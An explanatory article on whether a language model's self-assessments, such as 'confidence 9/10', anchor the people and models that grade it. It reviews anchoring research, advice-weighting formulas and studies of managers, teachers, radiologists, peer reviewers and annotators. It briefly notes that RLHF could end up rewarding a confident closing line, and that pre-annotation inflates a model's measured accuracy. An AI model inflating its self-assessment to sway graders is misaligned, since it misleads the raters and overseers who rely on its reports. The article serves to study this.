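# Does a Model's Self-Assessment Anchor the People and Models That Grade It?

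## What counts as a self-assessment and how anchoring is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often comment on the quality of their own answers. Suppose a model answers a medical question and adds "confidence 9/10". A person scoring the answer from 1 to 10 might give it a 7 instead of the 6 they would have given without that remark. The extra point could be a mistake, or it could be reasonable, because a model's confidence can be evidence of whether its answer is right. Developers use such scores to test and train models, so it matters whether these remarks influence the people and programs that do the scoring, and whether they should.

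### The statements and the graders

A self-assessment is any statement by a model about the quality or correctness of its own output. Stated confidence is a self-assessment expressed as a probability, a number on a scale, or words such as "certainly" or "I think". A self-grade is a score on the same scale the grader will use. "Confidence 9/10" is stated confidence because it refers to the chance that the answer is right, and a correct answer can still be badly explained. But a grader using a ten-point scale could easily read it as a self-grade.

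A proposed label or score is any judgment that a grader sees before deciding. It can be a self-grade, or it can come from a second model, a colleague, or an experimenter who generates it at random. Researchers have studied these outside proposals far more than self-grades, and the findings do not automatically apply to self-grades. A model grading its own answer may repeat the misunderstanding that caused its errors, while an outside grader will at least sometimes make different mistakes.

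Graders can be people or models. A rater is a person who grades outputs or labels data, and is called an "annotator" when labelling data. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. A reward model is a model trained on preference judgments to give any output a numerical score.

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of these choices, usually so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People don't read most of the answers in that last stage, so the training can reward at scale whatever raters rewarded in their sample, perhaps including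 a confident closing line.

### The wheel and the anchoring index

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment on how an arbitrary number affects people's estimates. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

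This is anchoring: the pull of a judgment towards a value seen beforehand, beyond what the value's information warrants. A simple measure of its strength, the anchoring index, divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index is calculated the same way for grades. If raters who see a self-grade of 4 grade an answer 6 on average, and raters who see a self-grade of 9 grade the same answer 7, the index is (7 − 6)/(9 − 4), or 0.2.

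Comparing a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one doesn't show what people would have estimated without an anchor. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) added a group that saw no anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. The unanchored group matters for grading because, if a model nearly always gives itself an 8 or a 9, raters will almost never see a low score. The useful comparison is then between raters who see the high score and raters who see no score.

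Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction, and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. A person tests whether the current value seems plausible, shifts it if it does not, and repeats until a value passes. Since a range of values will seem plausible, someone adjusting down from 65 stops near the top of the range, and someone adjusting up from 10 stops near the bottom.

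The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, in which people recall evidence that fits the anchor. On this account, someone who considers whether the answer could be 65 thinks of facts that would make it 65, and those facts are still in mind when they give their estimate. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022) repeats a standard example in which people estimate the average price of a German car. Before estimating, they think of luxury brands if the anchor was high and mass-market brands if it was low. The paper also cites work in which imagining the opposite of the anchor weakened the effect. A rater working this way would look for an answer's merits after seeing a 9 and for its faults after seeing a 4.

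Neither selective accessibility nor insufficient adjustment has done well under test. Harris et al. (2019) ran five experiments on selective accessibility and found no evidence for it, though they noted how robust anchoring itself is. Röseler and colleagues, who regard that model as falsified, tested insufficient adjustment. If people stop adjusting too soon, time pressure should leave their estimates even closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In the last study, 368 people saw a high or low number labeled as another participant's example answer, much like what a rater sees when a proposed score is on the screen. The anchors had a large effect. Participants under time pressure answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the others, but there was no significant difference in how far the anchors moved the two groups'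 estimates.

Psychologists can produce the anchoring effect almost at will but still disagree about why it happens. Designers of a grading screen could give raters more time, following the adjustment account, or ask them for reasons against the number, following the recall account, but theory gives no firm reason to expect either remedy to work.

### How large the effect is

Anchoring is among the most dependable findings in psychology, at least in its classic form. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested thirteen well-known effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Four of their questions tested anchoring: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The effect was statistically significant in every sample on every question.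 The difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 standard deviations for the distance to 2.42 for the births, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The original study's figure was 0.93, but it used a different design and calculation, so the replication does not show that the effect has grown.

The births question probably gave the largest effect because few people have any idea of the answer. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, a set of 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, separates the bias from people's uncertainty about what they are judging. Participants shifted further towards the anchor when the thing they judged was larger and their sense of it therefore less precise. So a larger shift on essays than on arithmetic need not reflect a stronger bias, because raters may be less sure what an essay deserves.

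The broadest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. About 94 percent of the variation between results is beyond what chance would produce, so the average is a poor predictor for any new setting. Effects were smaller or absent when the number was random, when people met it only in passing, or when it was on a different dimension from the judgment. Effects were also smaller when people were given incentives, contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman found. The wheel of fortune, the field's most famous demonstration, used a random number, a kind of anchor that has weak effects in the wider literature. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which varied the conditions experimentally on 1,968 people instead of comparing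 old studies, found that mental load and more extreme anchors both increased the effect, and both conditions are present when a tired rater grades a model that gave itself full marks.

Legal decisions are more like grading than trivia questions are, because a judge or juror weighs a case and then produces a number. Soatto cites research in which prosecutors' demands anchored judges' sentences. In a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues expected the size of the effect to depend partly on a study's method. The choice of comparison can change the measured effect, because comparing a high anchor with a low one combines two opposite pulls, while comparing an anchor with no anchor measures only one.

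Language models' answers to the original question also shift towards the anchor. When Soatto put it to GPT-3 (2020), the most probable answer was 9 percent after an anchor of 10 and 54 percent after an anchor of 65. Taken at face value, that is an index of 0.82, more than double the human figure. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel experiment on six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, which reveals shifts that a single sampled reply would miss. Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely. Valencia-Clavijo left the African-countries question out of the totals because the models' training data may have included the experiment, and cautions that a similar shift does not imply a similar cause. All of these models are long out of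 date, so their results are only of historical interest, but the method can be applied to current models.

The anchors in these studies came from a wheel, an experimenter, a prosecutor or a supposed fellow participant. None of the studies had people grade an answer whose author had supplied the number, so none tested the effect of a self-assessment.

### When moving towards the number is right

That gap matters because a wheel of fortune has nothing to do with Africa, while a self-assessment may carry information about the answer. How much it carries depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If nine in ten of the answers that a model marks "9/10" are correct, a rater who cannot check the answer and ignores the mark is ignoring evidence. But calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and writes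 "70 percent" under every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its statements don't help a rater tell the good answers from the bad. When a self-assessment is informative, a shift towards it is evidence of bias only if the shift is larger than that information justifies.

Researchers who study how people take advice have a measure suited to this. They ask for a first judgment, show the advice, ask for a final judgment, and compute the share of the distance that the person covered:

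weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If a rater first gives an answer a 6, then sees a self-grade of 9 and moves to 7, the weight is (7 − 6)/(9 − 6), or about 0.33.

To find the best weight, call the typical error of the human's first judgment s_h and the typical error of the model's self-grade s_m. Suppose that neither runs too high or too low on average, and that the two sets of errors are independent. If the rater puts weight w on the self-grade and 1 − w on the first judgment, the average squared error of the result is

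(1 − w)² s_h² + w² s_m²

and this is smallest when

w = s_h² / (s_h² + s_m²)

The more accurate the model's self-grades are relative to the rater's own judgment, the further the rater should move toward them. If both are equally accurate, the rater should average the two scores. If the rater is typically off by 1 point and the self-grade by 2, the best weight on the self-grade is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The best final score is then 6.6, so the rater who went to 7 moved too far.

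A rater who gives a self-grade too much weight can still be more accurate than if they had not seen it. In this example, the rater's typical error is 1 point without the self-grade, about 0.89 at the best weight of 0.2, and about 0.94 at the weight of 0.33 that the rater actually used. The error curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, so seeing the self-grade makes the rater less accurate only when its weight exceeds 0.4, twice the best weight.

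The formula assumes that the rater's and model's errors are independent and that the model's grades are accurate on average, but both assumptions look doubtful for self-grades in particular. A fluent answer with a hidden mistake may fool both the rater and the model, in which case the model's 9 adds little new information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the best weight falls from 0.2 to zero. If the model's self-grades instead average 2 points too high and the rater doesn't know this, the best weight falls to 1/9. A rater who does know can subtract the 2 points, treat the 9 as a 7, and keep the original weight. Raters therefore need some idea of how accurate a model's past self-grades were before they can use a new one well.

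*Seeking advice* reports that the most consistent finding in advice research is that people give others' estimates too little weight, which is called egocentric discounting, and that some experts treat AI predictions in the same way. This is the opposite of the rater's error in the example. The procedure may partly explain the difference, because participants in advice studies have usually committed to their own judgment first, and that judgment can also act as a starting value. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman that supplied no anchor, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence from 1 upwards and 2,250 among those who saw it from 8 downwards, presumably because each group extrapolated from its first few multiplications.

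### Telling bias from learning

Good answers tend to earn high marks from everyone, so self-grades and raters' scores would rise and fall together even if no rater ever saw a self-grade. Comparing the two is therefore not enough to show anchoring. Three designs test for it better, and each uses some form of blinding, which means withholding information from a grader, either permanently or until the grader has recorded a first judgment.

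One way to measure anchoring is to randomise the self-grade. Experimenters take a fixed set of answers and randomly attach to each a high self-grade, a low one or none at all. Quality is then equal across the groups on average, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the self-grade. This is the strongest evidence available that a self-assessment influences graders, and it measures the size of the effect directly. It does not show that the graders are making a mistake, because they may reasonably believe that the self-grade comes from a model with a decent record, and nobody has told them it was assigned at random.

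Telling graders that the number is random would make any shift towards it hard to justify, but the experiment would no longer resemble ordinary grading, and disclosure can have unexpected effects. In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, Ioannidis (2023) found that participants who were given more information about how the experimenters had arrived at an anchor relied on it more, not less as expected. A safer approach is to measure the shift with random numbers, measure the errors s_h and s_m separately with the model's real self-grades, and compare the weight graders use with the weight those errors justify.

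Another design keeps the genuine suggestions and splits the results by whether the suggestion was right. Over-reliance means doing worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, and under-reliance means failing to use a right one. For example, raters might judge 80 percent of answers correctly when working alone, 95 percent with a right suggestion, and 50 percent with a wrong one. The fall from 80 to 50 percent is serious over-reliance. Their overall accuracy would still rise to 90.5 percent if nine in ten suggestions were right, but it would fall to 77 percent if only six in ten were.

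The split therefore shows how much accuracy raters lose when the suggestions are wrong, and how accurate the suggestions must be to make up for that loss. It cannot show that a rater was unreasonable on any given item, because sensible use of imperfect evidence sometimes leads to mistakes. It also needs a comparison group that rates the same items without seeing the suggestions, since the answers that a model misjudges are likely to be hard for people too, and raters might have got them wrong anyway. Finally, it requires a known right answer, which is easy to get for a sum. For the quality of an essay, the "truth" is usually the average rating from a panel of experts, who must not have seen the suggestion either.

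The remaining design is withdrawal, in which raters grade a run of answers with self-grades in view and then grade more without them. If scores immediately return to their level before the self-grades appeared, the self-grades were affecting only the judgments they accompanied. If scores stay shifted, the raters have retained something, perhaps a better idea of what a good answer looks like. But raters who saw inflated self-grades may keep scoring too high, so a lasting shift counts as learning only if the later scores are also more accurate than those of raters who never saw self-grades. A quick return to the old level does not prove bias either, because a self-grade can be good evidence about one answer without helping the rater judge the next.

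## Managers, teachers and doctors who see a rating before giving their own

The closest human practice to a model grading its own answer is the annual performance review. Employees rate their own work, and their manager reads that rating before rating them on the same scale. In 2016 one company failed to show its managers the self-ratings, then showed them again the next year, an unplanned version of the withdrawal design. *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, analysed the company's records from 2015 to 2018 to find out how much the self-ratings influenced managers.

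### Managers who read a self-rating

The company is a US-based financial services firm with offices in more than 20 countries. Its employees rate themselves each October from 1 ("needing improvement") to 5 ("significantly outperforming"). In ordinary years, managers saw that rating before giving their own by the end of November, and usually met the employee in December to discuss it. The ratings helped decide bonuses and promotions. Employees rated themselves 3.52 on average, and managers rated them 3.22.

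The working paper attributes the 2016 lapse to a time crunch, while Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the published article attributes it to a software glitch. Either way, it was unintentional. Employees don't seem to have known about it, since their average self-rating that year was again 3.52.

The correlation between self-ratings and manager ratings fell from 0.46 in ordinary years to 0.41 in 2016, when managers could not see the self-ratings. In a regression that compares employees under the same manager, an extra point of self-rating went with an extra 0.466 points from the manager in ordinary years and 0.437 in 2016. The drop is statistically significant but small compared with the association that remained. Managers and employees still largely agreed about who had done well, presumably because both knew how the year had gone. Treating the ordinary correlation of 0.46 as a measure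 of influence would overestimate the influence several times over.

Managers also gave lower ratings in 2016, an average of 3.19 instead of 3.22. With adjustments for who worked at the firm that year, the drop was between 0.030 and 0.038 points. If 3.19 is what managers would have given without seeing the employees' self-ratings, then in ordinary years they moved about 9 percent of the way towards the average self-rating of 3.52 ((3.22 − 3.19)/(3.52 − 3.19)). The true effect might be larger, because the firm gave managers a target share of employees for each rating, which limited how far the average could move.

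But the lower average is less reliable evidence than the weaker correlation. It compares a single year with three others, so anything else that made managers harsher in 2016 would also lower the average. And when Bohnet and colleagues control for each employee's rating the year before, which leaves out people who had none, the 2016 ratings are 0.024 points higher than in other years, not lower. The link to self-ratings is still weaker with that control, and a generally harsh year would not obviously weaken it.

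Without the self-rating, managers appear to have relied more on the rating the employee had received the previous year. The correlation between that rating and the manager's new one rose from 0.38 to 0.43. In a regression that includes both earlier ratings, the coefficient on the self-rating fell from 0.410 to 0.352 in 2016, and the coefficient on the previous year's manager rating rose from 0.227 to 0.298. In the published version of the study, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025) conclude that managers anchored on previous years' ratings. But the data don't record whether managers looked those ratings up. They may have relied on their existing opinion of the employee, which the previous year's rating also reflects.

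In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, Bohnet said that managers must have gone back to the previous year's self-evaluations, whereas the paper tests the previous year's manager ratings. The effects of the two are hard to separate because managers had also seen self-ratings before giving those earlier ratings. A generous self-rating for 2015 could therefore have raised an employee's manager rating for 2016, even though no manager saw the employee's self-rating for 2016.

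The drop was larger for new employees, who had no earlier rating. New men averaged 2.84 in ordinary years and 2.71 in 2016, while new women averaged 2.83 and 2.77. This fits the idea that earlier ratings had limited the drop for everyone else. Ratings also fell more for new men than for new women, and men at this firm rated themselves higher than women did. That fits the idea that people who rate themselves generously lose most when the manager can't see their self-rating. However, the groups are small, and the new employees of 2016 may have differed from those of other years.

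Women in general did not gain in 2016, though the researchers had expected them to because women's self-ratings averaged 3.44 and men's 3.58. In ordinary years managers rated men 0.34 points lower than the men rated themselves, but rated women only 0.24 points lower. Managers were therefore already correcting for most of the difference in self-ratings, so removing the self-ratings could do little to help women. The only hint of a gain was among new employees, for women of colour, who rate themselves lowest of all, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Managers rated employees of colour lower than white employees every year, with or without the self-ratings, so anchoring doesn't explain that gap.

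We can't tell whether managers at this firm gave self-ratings too much weight, because the firm had no objective measure of performance. Employees know about work their managers never saw, so it is sensible for managers to learn from self-ratings. The higher average is harder to defend, because managers who knew that employees tend to rate themselves generously could have used the self-ratings to tell employees apart without raising everyone's rating, unless they thought their own unprompted ratings were too harsh. The company was concerned enough to stop sharing self-ratings with managers.

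Two laboratory experiments cited by Bohnet and colleagues are cleaner tests of influence than the firm's records, because they assigned self-ratings at random and included a group that saw none. Klimoski and Inks (1990) and Shore, Adams and Tashchian (1998) had participants rate another participant's work. Participants who saw a low self-rating gave lower ratings than those who saw none, and participants who saw a high one gave higher ratings.

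That is direct evidence that an author's own grade can pull a grader's rating up or down, although the authors were people. It is uncertain whether the same holds for models. A manager has to defend the rating to the employee in December, which is a reason to stay close to the employee's number, while a rater doesn't have to defend a rating to a model. A manager has also seen only part of the year of work that an employee's self-rating covers, while a rater can usually read the whole of a model's answer.

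### Teachers who correct a proposed mark

With schoolwork, researchers can set the right mark in advance and measure how much seeing a wrong one affects graders. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, worth 8, and others saw one, worth 2, so the existing mark was either three points too low or three points too high. The researchers also randomised whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

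When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it missed the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average, and those who thought an AI had given it missed by about 1.6. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds raises it to 0.30 points, the basis for the paper's headline figure of 22 percent. The unadjusted figure is also a fair comparison because the labels were assigned at random, and it falls within the adjusted estimate's margin of error (0.10 to 0.50). When the proposed mark was too generous, teachers missed by about 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

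Every teacher in the experiment saw a 5, so the results measure the effect of the label and can't show how much the mark itself influenced anyone. Goulas and colleagues do write that teachers anchored strongly on the mark, and the size of the misses makes that plausible. If teachers would have given exactly 8 without seeing a mark, a miss of 1.4 points means they moved almost half of the way from 8 to 5. That would be a striking amount, given that the checklist determined most of the score they gave.

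But teachers might not have given 8. In comments at the end of the survey, some explained that they consider more than the number of right answers when marking. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A teacher who gives 4 to work worth 2 may be influenced by the 5, or may just be kind. Having a group of teachers mark the same work without a proposed mark would have distinguished between these explanations.

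It is also unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the AI seemed more competent, and in their statistical model, perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the label's effect. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the generous condition, though the gap was narrower when the mark was harsh. They also rated ability after giving their own marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The teachers deferred to the harsh AI even though their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so a grader's stated distrust of AI is evidently a poor guide to whether the grader will correct it.

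The label seems to matter even less in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Findings about proposals from people may therefore apply fairly well to proposals from machines. In these experiments, no grader was told that the proposed mark came from whoever produced the work, which is how a self-grade would be labelled. If models' self-grades err mainly by being too generous, the teachers' results for generous marks are more relevant, and the source made no detectable difference to those results.

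### Radiologists who see an AI's reading

Radiologists grade mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from a clearly normal image to one that strongly suggests cancer. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the system's suggested categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

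Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with the AI's estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each trainee saw only one version of a case.

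| Readers | Judgment | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced (11) | BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced (11) | BI-RADS category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced (5) | BI-RADS category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early trainees (10) | What to do next | 77.3% | 45.3% |
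| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced trainees (10) | What to do next | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. Wrong estimates had almost no effect on the advanced trainees in the second study. In the first, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The trainees read a written list of findings, which leaves less room for doubt than an image does, and people in doubt move further towards an anchor.

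Neither study included readings with no suggestion, so the gaps in the table combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have graded only 30 percent correctly, most of the gap came from the help of right suggestions. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did attach both kinds of estimate to the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain their gap.

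The radiologists may have been reasonable to follow the suggestions. The system had just been right ten times in a row, which gave them some reason to trust it, and nobody warned them that almost a third of its later suggestions would be wrong. Sánchez points out that this error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study shows that experts will follow wrong suggestions from a source they have reason to trust, but its percentages would not apply in an ordinary clinic.

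The trainees often noticed when the AI's estimate was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the estimate was 4 when it was sensible and 2 when it was wrong. Even so, in 19.4 percent of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they then recommended the action that the wrong estimate implied. Checking only graders' scores could therefore miss some of a suggestion's influence on their decisions.

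Two other studies did include unaided readings, so they can show over-reliance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without marks from an AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63.3 percent unremarkable without the marks and only 23.3 percent with them. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3 percent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Still, all three groups did about equally well without the marks, which supports the explanation that less experienced readers are misled more, not merely that they are worse at the task.

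The other study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, found that mammogram readers detected fewer cancers where the AI had flagged nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the tool, and eye tracking showed that they examined the images slightly less. Although there was no score on the screen, they seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a judgment that there was nothing to find. A grader who is used to seeing a model flag its own doubts might likewise read an answer less carefully when the model flags none, though this study didn't test that.

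The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of cases with the tool and 21 percent without it. In one published example, the tool put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this image unaided, but only two did so with the marks in view. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, readers were responding to the size of the score as well as the presence of a mark, which would be closer to anchoring than anything else in the study. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the unaided reading always came first, but it would not explain why readers missed more cancers.

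Both effects might look different when readers have already committed to a view. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainees grade 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later they graded them again with an AI's level of suspicion on the screen, next to their own first grade. They changed only 9.7 percent of the grades, mostly for the better by the standard of two expert radiologists. Of the breasts the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, the trainees identified 72.0 percent the first time and 82.3 percent the second.

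This study can't establish that recording a first grade protects people from wrong suggestions. The trainees may have changed few grades because most already matched the AI's, or because their own first grades anchored them. They did no second reading without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. People who stick to their first view also miss corrections when the AI is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight.

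### Reviewers of scientific papers

Academic peer review offers a direct test of whether a grader's own first score acts as an anchor. Reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply, and can then change the score. Authors often complain that reviewers barely change their scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 108 researchers. One group scored a flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and revised their scores. The other group saw only the corrected version. If first scores were anchors, the first group's revised scores should have stayed below the second group's scores. The flawed version did get lower scores at first, but the revised scores did not differ significantly from the second group's.

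This counts against a large effect, but a trial of this size could miss a small one. The reviewers also had an unusually good reason to change their minds, because the paper had changed. A rater who sees a self-grade next to an unchanged answer has no similar reason to reconsider. The first score was also the reviewer's own, so the trial is weak evidence about scores that come from somebody else.

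In *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) have since tested AI assistance for reviewers on a much larger scale, with a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Their system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent the reviewers suggestions about vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews. The trial shows that many reviewers will act on an AI's advice about their writing. It doesn't test anchoring on a proposed score, because the reviewers had already written their reviews and the system commented on the text without offering a score.

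Scores in AI-assisted reviews were also 0.14 points higher than in unassisted ones. An AI that proposed generous scores could produce that gap, but so could other things. Reviewers choose whether to use AI, and those who do may be more lenient, busier or less sure of their opinion. An AI that only helps with the wording might also soften a reviewer's criticism, and the reviewer might then raise the score to match the text. To test for anchoring, a conference would have to show a proposed score to randomly selected reviewers before they settled on their own.

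## Annotators who see a model's proposed labels

In many labelling projects, a model first gives each item a label, such as the topic of a comment or the grammatical role of a word. An annotator sees this label before deciding whether to accept or correct it. This practice is called pre-annotation. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces its use in language research to the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically analysed English text. The Treebank's makers reported in 1993 that correcting a program's output was much faster than labelling from scratch and gave better, more consistent labels.

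Saving time is still the usual reason for showing annotators a model's labels. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and then labelled without seeing the model's choices. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 percent longer, so the researchers kept showing the model's labels for the next 160 texts. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project to label what texts reveal about their speakers, had annotators record their own labels before seeing the model's because the researchers were worried about anchoring.

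The proposed labels in these projects describe other people's words or pictures, so they are not self-assessments. But each label is also the model's answer to the labelling task, and an annotator who accepts it in effect marks that answer correct. This matters whenever researchers use the corrected labels to measure how good the model is.

### Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the practice in a preregistered experiment, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They hired crowdworkers to label 200 quotes from recorded discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up the 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The preprint reports 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, while the conference version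 reports 350 annotators. The numbers below are from the preprint.

A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, either as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as answers already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and again with 200 quotes from discussions in Boston. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to the error rates of current models.

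The suggestions did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that they would. Annotators in the control group took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those who saw GPT-4's labels took between 66 and 79. The annotators who saw labels probably spent some of the extra time on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

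Annotators who saw suggestions for the New York quotes reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better on comprehension checks, which annotators failed 11.6 percent of the time overall. The checks were easy, so they could have missed a real improvement, but the results don't show that the extra confidence was justified.

Seeing suggestions changed the labels a great deal. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators gave only 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they gave between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the display. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them, which fits the experiment in which physicians followed wrong advice about equally often whichever source it was attributed to. The display did affect unanimity, as all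 five annotators gave 8 percent of the proposed labels when they worked unaided and 38 percent when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

Majority voting doesn't protect against this kind of influence and can increase it. Suppose each of five annotators has a 40 percent chance of giving a particular label unaided and a 70 percent chance after seeing it proposed. If they decide separately, the chance that at least three of them give the label rises from 32 to 84 percent. Voting cancels out mistakes that annotators make independently, but seeing the same suggestion pushes them all toward the same mistake.

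The shift was large enough to change what a researcher would conclude from the discussions. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination, with 4 quotes out of 200. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, it had 19 quotes and tied for second place.

These results don't show that the assisted labels were worse. Annotators choosing among 20 labels will overlook some that fit, and *WhoSaidIt* reports several cases where a model caught a label that people had missed. The control group's labels are also an unreliable standard, because agreement among the workers in a trial run was low to medium. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with and did not plant wrong suggestions, so they could not distinguish over-reliance from sensible use of a second opinion. They did show that the labels depended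 heavily on whether annotators had seen GPT-4's choices.

### How a model's measured performance rises

That dependence causes trouble when the corrected labels become the answer key for testing the same model. Suppose that annotators working independently agree with a model on 70 percent of items. They then see the model's labels first, and adopt them on 30 percent of the items where they would otherwise have disagreed. Measured agreement becomes

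0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79

The model is no better than before. More generally, if a is the unaided rate of agreement and r is the share of the remaining items on which annotators adopt the model's label, the measured rate is

a + (1 − a) × r

The higher figure could still be more accurate, because the independent annotators may have made mistakes that the model's labels corrected. But 79 percent would be the model's true accuracy only if the labels that annotators adopted were right and the ones they rejected were wrong. We cannot tell whether they were from the assisted labels alone.

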